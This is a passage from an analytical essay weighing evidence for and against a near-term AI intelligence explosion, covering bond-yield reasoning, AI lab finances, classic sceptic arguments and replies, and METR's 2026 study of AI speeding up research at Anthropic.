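where *ρ* is how impatient people are, *δ* is the yearly risk that everyone dies, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

The table applies this reasoning to a ten-year bond, with *ρ* = 1%, *θ* = 1 and ordinary growth of 2% a year. Explosive growth means 20% a year from the third year on. When the future is uncertain, the calculation averages the bond's value to savers across the possible outcomes and converts the result into a yearly rate.

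| What savers expect | Real yearly yield |
|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of explosive growth | 4.7% |
| 50% chance of explosive growth | 7.8% |
| Certain explosive growth | About 17% |
| 20% chance that everyone dies before the bond pays out | 5.3% |

A modest chance of explosive growth raises the yield only modestly, because savers value money most in the futures where they aren't rich.

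The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.04% in early December 2026, before adjusting for inflation. The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2%, and the pay figures in the productivity release imply that prices rose by about 3.5% over the past year. If investors expect inflation between those two rates, the real yield is between about 1.5% and 3%, which in this model is too low to be consistent with even a 20% chance of explosive growth. In Empiricrafting's interview *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, Smith suggests that markets expect significant growth but not a transformation of civilisation. He expects land, energy and slow-moving sectors to hold growth back.

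However, the model is too crude to rule out small probabilities. In the 2010s the American economy grew by about 2% a year and real yields were mostly below 1%, so the model's baseline can be off by two percentage points, more than the effect of a 20% chance of explosive growth. Government borrowing, inflation fears and the cost of building data centres also affect yields. How yields respond to news may be more informative. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term yields had typically fallen after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas rising expectations of explosive growth should have raised them.

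The argument also assumes that ordinary savers would share in the growth. If most of it went to the owners of AI companies, people worried about their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. This is plausible, given that labour's share of American output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.

Finally, markets can be wrong, and few traders would profit from correcting this mistake. Someone who bet on rising rates might wait years for the payoff, and the winnings would be worth little if everyone had become rich and nothing if everyone had died. Low rates are good evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon. They are weaker evidence that investors have thought carefully about the question, and weaker still that AI research won't accelerate, because bond yields depend on how much people expect to consume, not on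 the pace of research.

### How much AI companies need everyone else

Today's ordinary economic figures are stronger evidence against explosive economic growth by 2030 than against an explosion that begins inside a laboratory by then. Some numbers, again invented, illustrate the difference. If explosive economic growth were due by 2030, one might already expect much faster adoption and productivity growth, so figures as ordinary as today's might have a probability of 50%, compared with 97% if it weren't due. Those figures would lower a 20% estimate of explosive growth to about 11%. If an explosion were due to begin in a laboratory by 2030, such figures might have a probability of 90%, and a 20% estimate of that explosion would fall only to about 19%.

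Laboratories are still connected to the economy, though, most obviously through money. If OpenAI had to pay its $750 billion in equal instalments by the end of 2030, it would owe about $180 billion a year. Even if it spent all its current revenue on this, it would be about $130 billion short each year. It had just over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it could keep going for about a year without more customers, more investors or easier terms. Real payments will probably start lower and rise later, which would give it longer.

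Investors are still funding AI companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. But OpenAI recently reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round, and higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive. If AI still earns too little by 2029, a fall in share prices could leave laboratories with less computing power for research. Disappointing sales are therefore a better argument against an explosion in 2030 than against one in 2027, for which companies have already raised much of the money.

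AI labs also need hardware they don't make. An intelligence explosion driven by software could begin on existing chips, but someone would have to keep paying for the chips and electricity. A lab short of money could move chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose the revenue from those customers.

Data may matter most after AI research is automated. To learn nursing, negotiation or how to run a factory, a model may need records of real work and its results. If businesses adopt AI slowly, those records will also accumulate slowly. A laboratory may then have to wait for them, unless automated researchers find the more efficient way of learning that Davidson expects.

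## Do brains, geniuses and institutions show that intelligence cannot rapidly improve itself?

Nobody has yet seen an AI system improve itself without human help, so sceptics often reason from kinds of intelligence they know better. Surgeons can't operate on their own brains, very clever people rarely change the world, and science has been improving its own methods for centuries without causing an intelligence explosion. Each comparison is evidence about AI only if AI shares whatever prevents an explosion in the familiar case. People can copy software, edit it and run it in many places at once, and these differences from brains often matter here.

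### Operating on your own brain

In his talk on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski says he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. His argument has three premises:

1. A brain is so interconnected that nobody can improve an ability by working on one part.
2. AI systems may be just as interconnected.
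3. A very fast takeoff requires some feature of an AI system that can be improved repeatedly, each time making the system better at improving itself.

Matthew Gray replies for MIRI that this is one of the obvious ways people and AI might differ. If an AI system discovered that it could replace multiplication with an operation that takes less computation, it could patch itself, restart and work faster. It could also copy its own code and build a modified "child".

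Cegłowski's second premise has held up fairly well, since nobody can yet point to the weights that make a language model good at research. But researchers have improved models for years by changing the training code, the data and the tools around the model, which are separate from its weights and much easier to edit. A closer comparison than surgery would be a school that could rerun a pupil's whole childhood with a new curriculum and keep the better of the two adults. Cegłowski partly concedes this when he says that nobody can improve a trained system except by retraining it on more data. Retraining a large model takes months, so his argument is a reason to expect slower rounds of improvement, but not to expect none.

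The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument about IQ in a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*. He wrote that believers in an explosion must assume that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350. Real people, however clever, have found no way to do anything like this. The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* replies that the step seems implausible only because it is so large. It argues that going from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and that fifty such steps would be enough to reach 350.

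Smaller steps don't remove the difficulty, because each could be harder than the last. If every point took a week, fifty points would take about a year. If the first took a week and each of the others took 10% longer than the one before, all fifty would take about 22 years. An IQ of 300 is also strange to reason about, since IQ tests rank people against one another and nobody has come close to that score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on the assumption that all minds fit on a single scale. Such predictions don't need that assumption, because an explosion only requires AI to get better at AI research.

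Chiang also doubted that intelligent systems have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding how the systems work. The blog post argues that computing power is such a knob, since developers have made models much better by using more of it, without understanding the resulting networks. This is a good answer to the claim that improvement requires understanding. But when a company improves its AI by buying more chips, the AI is not improving itself.

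### The compiler that compiles itself

Chiang had a better example in compilers, because they are software that really does work on itself. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler arranges those instructions so that they run faster. Suppose programmers write the source code for a new compiler that makes programs run twice as fast as the old one did:

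1. The old compiler translates the new compiler's source code. The result produces fast programs but is slow itself, because the old compiler made it.
2. This slow version translates the same source code again, which takes an hour. The result produces fast programs and is also fast itself.
3. The fast version translates the source code once more, in half an hour. The result is identical to the version that made it, and so is the result of every later round.

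The gains stop because a faster compiler is no better at optimising. It applies the same techniques its programmers wrote into its source code, only faster. A compiler also has to preserve what each program does, which limits how much it can change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to behave differently, discussed the same example in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He compared the compiler to someone who buys a single bond and never reinvests the interest. An investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% who spends the interest receives $5,000 every year. If the investor reinvests four-fifths of the interest instead, the holding grows 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years. A comment on the post adds that a self-improving process can stall for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded.

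Some improvements to AI, like the compiler's, work only once. Gray's arithmetic takes less computation, but a system that has already replaced its multiplications gains nothing by replacing them again. AI that works on AI research is more like the investor who reinvests. The compiler doesn't search for new improvements, but an AI researcher that runs twice as fast can try more ideas, if it has enough computing power for the experiments, and a more capable one may have better ideas. However, the investor's wealth only grows at a steady rate, and an explosion needs the rate itself to rise. The compiler example shows that software doesn't have to explode once it can work on itself, but not that AI research will stall.

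Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in 2008. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he thought that a process capable of significantly improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (explode) when turned on itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. So far, progress has been somewhere between these two outcomes. AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress, but people still do part of the work, so nobody has tested his claim on a process that runs entirely by itself.

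### Brilliant people who change little

Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. He argues that a superintelligence might be just as unambitious and never try to improve itself. Gray replies that companies can make money from systems that solve more problems, but have no such reason to build the perfect *World of Warcraft* player. This answers the argument. AI systems do research today because people assign it to them, and if a model didn't do the work, its developers would train it differently.

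François Chollet's argument about clever people, which MIRI quotes, is more serious. He says that if brains determined how well people solve problems, those with extraordinarily high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and gain exceptional control over their surroundings. They don't, so he concludes that something other than their brains must limit them.

In his reply, Yudkowsky first quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who names exceptional people with exceptional achievements: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen also disputes Chollet's premise. He argues that people differ very little in mental ability on any absolute scale, yet these small differences have a lot to do with who gets rich or does important research, even at the highest levels that tests can reliably measure.

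Yudkowsky's second reply is that even Einstein had a brain of the usual human size and design, not one a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. We therefore can't infer from the differences among people what a much bigger difference would achieve. The same reasoning applied to chimpanzees could lead someone to conclude that no human could reach the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

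This defeats Chollet's argument as a proof that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, but it leaves open how much a machine far more intelligent than John von Neumann would achieve. The chimpanzee example also supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because people have language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge as well as better brains. Without that language and knowledge, people would not have reached the Moon either, which is roughly Chollet's point.

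### Alone on a desert island

Chollet and Cegłowski both think that intelligence belongs to civilisations more than to individuals. Cegłowski's example is *Gilligan's Island*, an American sitcom in which a brilliant professor makes a radio out of coconuts, but he and his fellow castaways never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski adds that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on an island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. Chollet notes that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He concludes that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that one such AI could not design its successor alone any more than one of us could.

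Gray thinks the opposite follows. A data centre could run an Einstein on every server, so a single rack would hold a large group of them. They could start from humanity's accumulated knowledge, and each could share what it learned with all the others. This reply is strong because it works even if Chollet is right that achievement depends on a society of minds. But copies of one model may share the same blind spots, so they could all miss an error that a more varied group of people would have noticed.

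Yudkowsky adds two examples from games. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online, which suggests that large groups of people combine their abilities badly. AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go. Both examples refute the general claim that no single mind can outdo a civilisation's combined effort. They are less informative about AI research, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and each game has a clear winner, whereas a research experiment may take weeks and its result may still be ambiguous.

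Intel's designers would still have most of their expertise on the island, but no factories, mines or power stations. Like Cantrill's hardware faults, this counts more against an explosion that needs new chips than against one in software.

Cegłowski also argues that minds need a childhood because they learn by dealing with the world at its own pace, and that more intelligent animals take longer to grow up. Gray replies that machines can pool experience. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in twenty years. On Gray's figures, a system trained on one year of records from Britain's National Health Service would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. That would be a great advantage wherever good records exist, but it wouldn't help with skills nobody has recorded.

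Chollet's most radical claim is that general intelligence does not exist. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to explain why the theorem matters so little. Across all possible sequences of heads and tails, no rule for predicting the next toss does better than guessing. But if a coin has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times, it is probably biased, and Laplace's rule of succession gives about a two-thirds chance of heads next time. The rule works for a coin with any bias and does little harm if the coin is fair. When tosses repeat in the order heads, tails, tails, a person who notices the pattern will do better still.

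So in a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, and on this point the reply fully answers the argument. The forum post *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* agrees that it doesn't matter whether a superintelligence would be helpless in a completely random universe, because we don't live in one.

### Would it have happened already?

Chollet also argues that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. If one brain could do it, he says in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), it would have happened by now. T. J. Rodgers, founder of the chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, made a similar argument about singularities, comparing them to extraterrestrial life: "if it were there, we would have seen it by now." *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections with replies, quotes him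 and answers only "Not true."

A better answer is that the conditions for an explosion did not exist until recently, and may not exist even now. By 1960 billions of people had lived and none had been to the Moon, because nobody had built a big enough rocket. For most of history there were no computers, and AI has been able to do much AI research only in the last few years. Rodgers's comparison with aliens suggests another version of the argument, in which a superintelligence on another planet would have spread far enough for us to notice. But the same would be true of any civilisation that colonised other stars, so the lack of any sign of one may only show that such civilisations are rare.

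The argument has some force against the idea that an explosion could start from a simple program. Researchers proposed studying self-improvement at the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Hall (2007) reported in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that could keep learning and improving had failed consistently for half a century, and that critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Those failures show that an explosion needs a more capable starting point than the programs of that period, but not how much more capable.

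### Does computational complexity forbid it?

Some problems get harder very quickly as they grow. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through ten cities has 181,440 routes to choose from, and with twenty cities he has about 60 million billion. Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work increases in such cases. Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold have both used it to argue that AI will not race ahead of people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern lays out the reasoning, which in brief runs as follows:

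1. Most problems that an intelligent agent needs to solve are of this kind.
2. Even a much better machine can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than people can.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
4. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run, so AI will not change much.

Gwern rejects every step. The theory's most discouraging results are usually about finding perfect answers in the worst case. In practice, computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the best possible. The theory also deliberately ignores how fast a particular machine runs, though speed can make an enormous difference. People can also often replace a hard problem with an easier one, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor for robots that can't see well.

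Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares a 2016 chess program, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882. Under the standard rating formula, the program would score 94% of the points on average. If we ignore draws, it would win 99.8% of best-of-five matches.

Naam applies the argument to the design of minds. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. The new system would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and progress would stop. Gwern points out that the AI could do better just by copying itself. Naam also assumes that computing power is fixed. Without that assumption, his model only implies that each gain in intelligence is harder than the last, and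 an AI system might be able to make up for that by getting more computers.

Complexity theory doesn't make an explosion impossible. The same theorems apply to people and chimpanzees, yet people are far more intelligent. But Gwern's way around rising difficulty needs more hardware, which takes time and money to build. Naam's argument is much more convincing as a claim that improvement will slow down if each step is harder than the last and nothing offsets the added difficulty.

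### When good ideas get harder to find

Most of these analogies are poor evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The theorems don't rule one out, and neither does the argument that one would have happened already. The analogies to brain surgery and the IQ ladder work only if a mind can't be copied and edited, which is true of people but not of software. The compiler, the island and the need for a childhood are more informative about speed, because each points to something that could slow AI down. The best evidence on speed comes from science, which Chollet thinks may be the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI.

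Scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments, computers and mathematics, which help them discover more. Yet Chollet finds that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. Researchers have to train for longer and specialise more narrowly as knowledge accumulates. In an interview on the *AI Podcast*, he accepted that one can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

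Chollet's stronger claim is that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress. Yudkowsky easily answers this by pointing out that the world economy has grown exponentially. But exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this example doesn't support an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's account of recent science, and blames the pattern on human bureaucracies and the need to teach every new person from scratch. Software could avoid the teaching, but he gives no evidence that a huge number of AI researchers would organise themselves better, so his claim about bureaucracy only shifts the burden of proof.

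Chollet also wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster while their computers ran at the usual speed, and guesses that progress might be fifty times faster. Little evidence supports that exact figure, but it is hard to believe that progress would be no faster at all.

Science also lacks part of the feedback that an explosion would need. A discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, so the number of scientists has depended on population and budgets. If AI did the research, each advance could supply more or better researchers.

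David Thorstad turned Chollet's intuition into a more precise argument against the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years or even months. Riley Harris, who summarised the paper, describes four of his reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their chips about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but on one leading estimate the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.
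- Components that are slow to improve act as bottlenecks.
- Physical limits and rising costs become more restrictive as technology advances.
- Better hardware brings much smaller gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also finds the arguments for an explosion weak. Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet he could design a computer. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the thesis held at one time, but an explosion needs it to keep holding. Nick Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant research effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, but the effort had grown enormously. Thorstad concludes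 that we should consider an explosion unlikely until someone produces better evidence.

Computer chips are weaker evidence against rapid self-improvement than they seem. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace stayed the same, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of capacity, even though ideas were getting harder to find. If the extra capacity had supplied proportionally more researchers, progress would have sped up.

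Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double the supply of chip designers, so Thorstad's fourth reason is more important than his first. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability also grows that slowly, the extra doublings matter much less. However, a linear gain on one scale can be exponential on another, as with chess ratings, and there is no agreed scale for research ability.

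A commenter on Harris's summary made a similar point about the economy as a whole. He cited Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who used standard models of economic growth in which ideas get harder to find. These models still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most useful work and extra output can pay for more AI workers. A defender of Thorstad replied that diminishing returns were only one of several reasons for doubt and were never meant to be decisive. That is reasonable, but the defender thereby concedes that the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't rule out acceleration by itself.

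Another reader argued that bottlenecks are less rigid than Thorstad suggests, because developers short of data can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more. These substitutes help only as long as they are good enough. Thorstad is also a little too strict in requiring the proportionality thesis to keep holding. An explosion needs it to hold only from the point where AI takes over the research until AI is far more capable than people.

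A third reader asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would change Thorstad's mind. The obvious answer is a measurement of whether AI adds to research faster than the research gets harder, which is to say whether the returns parameter is above 1. Until there is a good measurement, Thorstad is right that anyone confident of an explosion needs to give an argument for it. But a forecaster still has to choose a probability, and the lack of a good argument for acceleration doesn't justify choosing one near zero.

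## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If an intelligence explosion were coming soon, we might expect AI research to be speeding up already. In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued that there was no sign of this. Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, so sceptics can no longer simply point to a steady trend. But AI can speed up research without starting a loop that keeps itself going, and people who accept the same facts disagree about where they lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described this division among observers, some of whom saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was on its way, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software.

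### Naam's case

In his guest post on Noah Smith's blog, Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. AI works with increasing autonomy from Type 2 to Type 4, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Returns accelerate only in Type 5, carrying AI to superintelligence. Naam thinks companies have made real progress on Types 1 and 2, since AI already helps their researchers and powerful models can train smaller ones. He has seen no clear evidence of Type 3, despite some strong claims by Alibaba, and none of Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts it will lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

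His best evidence comes from OpenAI, which published figures on how often its models completed internal research tasks with and without human help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded unaided only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded unaided 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes.

Benchmarks suggest much longer horizons. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Naam estimates 80% horizons of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that METR's time horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the ECI. The *AI 2027* scenario had also expected about 11 hours by July 2026. Naam's estimates are 16 and 44 times as long as OpenAI's 15 minutes. He admits that he is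 comparing different kinds of task, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. METR's *Notes* lists a finding that supports him. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of a popular programming benchmark.

The gap might not last long. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, AI's time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year. If OpenAI's research horizon grew as fast, it would reach four hours in about 14 months and 11 hours in about 20. But it hardly seems to have grown, which is a bigger problem for anyone expecting an explosion than the gap itself. The result for July was similar to the average for the whole seven months. This may be because researchers gave better models harder tasks of the same length. If so, the models could have improved without the measured horizon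 growing, but OpenAI's figures aren't enough to confirm this.

AI could also speed up research a lot even if it can only complete short tasks without help. If a model does an hour's work in five minutes and a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, the researcher saves 45 minutes even though the model couldn't finish the work alone. So the figures are good evidence that people still have to supervise the research, but much weaker evidence that AI isn't making it faster.

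Anthropic's figures lead to a similar conclusion. In September 2026 the company published an R&D Automation Index, in which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Naam notes that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none of them autonomously. "Leading" means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even so, the increase is fast for six months, and it is hard to reconcile with the flat line at OpenAI unless the two companies differ greatly or are measuring different things.

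### How strong is the loop?

Naam estimates from his own model that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A simpler calculation illustrates the size of that shortfall. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency needs twice as much research as the one before. To keep a steady pace without more people or chips, AI would have to double the speed of research with each doubling of efficiency. If its contribution were five times too weak, each doubling would speed research up by only a fifth of a doubling, a factor of 2^(1/5), or about 15%. The next doubling would then take 74% longer than the last. If the contribution were ten times too weak, the speed-up would be 7% and the next doubling would take 87% longer.

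Naam says he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI, and he wants better data. Another problem is that the loop's strength will probably change. If AI did its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50% to 60% would increase the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.5 times, but raising it from 90% to 95% would double it, from 10 to 20 times. The loop can therefore look far too weak for an intelligence explosion while people do much of the work, and still become strong near full automation. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, so getting from 90% to 95% could take longer than getting to 90%.

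### The rising price of progress

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress is getting more expensive, according to a summary on Noahpinion. This counts against an explosion only if AI doesn't make research cheaper as quickly. Suppose each step forward needs 50% more research than the one before. If each step also lets companies get 50% more research for their money, the price of a step stays the same. If it lets them get only 20% more, the price rises by 25% each time (1.5 ÷ 1.2), and progress slows unless spending keeps rising.

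We can't tell from the trend in past spending which of these will happen, because until recently AI did very little of the research that the money bought. The trend does show how much AI will have to contribute. METR's *Notes* also list a July 2026 piece by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on the economics of recursive self-improvement. They discuss a paper that models how AI may accelerate research, and treat as a separate question whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Garicano and Imas's result bears mainly on that second question, so it could be right even if AI has already doubled the pace of research.

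### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI models to succeed in AI research as they have in mathematics, partly because answers in both fields are easy to check. In 2026, he says, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He attributes the mathematical results largely to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and thinks AI research contains plenty of easy discoveries that models could make in the same way.

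Patel also expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work as a person. He says today's models already work about ten times as fast as people and don't need nights or weekends off. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so this comes to 10 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42 times as much work, close to his figure. He predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times as many reinforcement-learning environments (the practice tasks models learn from) as exist today.

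Naam agrees with part of this. He expects narrow superintelligence wherever machines can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers entirely in software, including in formal mathematics and parts of computer science. They disagree about how much of AI research is like that. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new way of training a model requires training one, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Thinking 50 times as fast does not give a researcher 50 times as many chips for experiments. Better judgement about which experiments to run would reduce the number needed, but it would have to improve a great deal to make up the difference.

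A shortage of expertise may also limit Patel's practice tasks. If companies still need human specialists to design good ones, as Peter McIntyre found, automated engineers could produce a huge number of tasks that teach models very little. Patel's comparison is a good reason to expect fast progress on the parts of AI research that have reliable tests that are easy to run. But it doesn't show how much of AI research those parts make up, and the slower parts could limit overall progress.

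### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine the whole process in one company, and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the evidence, which included benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in different kinds of training, headcounts, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

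METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's internal capability index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

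It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. For the AECI figure, that is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. An Associated Press report carried by KSL quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR's account largely agrees with Naam's on how much supervision AI still needs, but it contradicts his claim that progress had not yet sped up.

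METR also looked at whether AI research might be held back by limits on new algorithms, on computing power for training or experiments, or on data. It saw no evidence that any of these bottlenecks would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. But its understanding of them had changed several times during the study, and it said it was not confident in this assessment. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, which is unfortunate because whether the acceleration continues depends more on these bottlenecks than on anything that happened in the past year.

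The findings are more credible because METR had not expected them. In the summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explained that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Other inputs would have to increase greatly to produce one. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

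Anthropic had not obviously been boasting, either. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that the company issued in August and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it works with give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to welcome evidence that its research was going well.

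### Redactions and a possibly slow baseline

Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. The company had also refused a small number of requests for data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

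McCandlish's second reason is serious for anyone who fears an explosion, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, a situation METR called far from ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR staff who worked on the study settled on a factor of about 2.

Even someone who had seen all the evidence could doubt that the figure applies to research in general, because the AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and models could be improving faster on those than on messy work. METR listed this among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It also listed reasons it might have underestimated it, including signs that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

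The estimate is also sensitive to the baseline. In an invented example, a company that used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19 has sped up 1.9 times. But if its early progress was unusually slow and 13 points a year would have been normal, the speed-up is only about 1.5 times. METR thought Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually low. After Mythos Preview came out, Benjamin Todd had argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have been catching up, since it had been behind on the public ECI. A company that is catching up improves faster than the field even if the field is not accelerating.

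METR's figure covers only Anthropic. Smith still describes progress on the public ECI, which includes models from many companies, as rapid but steady. The two results are compatible because much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration comes from models it has not released. The Indian Express lists three of these models, whose training finished between July and October.

### Twelve times faster, by their own account

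Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than METR's estimate would suggest. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

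A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be real. If AI made half of the company's research work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the research as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)). But the poll results would be much the same if the staff were overestimating the gains.

Programmers have misjudged how much AI speeds them up before. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Experts were wrong too. According to the trial's summary, reproduced by Language Log, economists had predicted that AI would cut working time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%. The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure doesn't tell us how AI affects programmers' speed now. The error in people's judgement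 is more likely to have lasted, since a better model doesn't help its users estimate how long a task would have taken without it.

METR tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025, recruiting 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones at $50 an hour. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were badly distorted. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, explains that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for an experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks and leaves out the two that would take a day by hand and an hour with AI. A trial of the remaining eight will miss most of the benefit. METR therefore thought the true speed-up could be much higher than it had measured, and began redesigning the study. Some people shared the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain, which Bowley calls a misreading.

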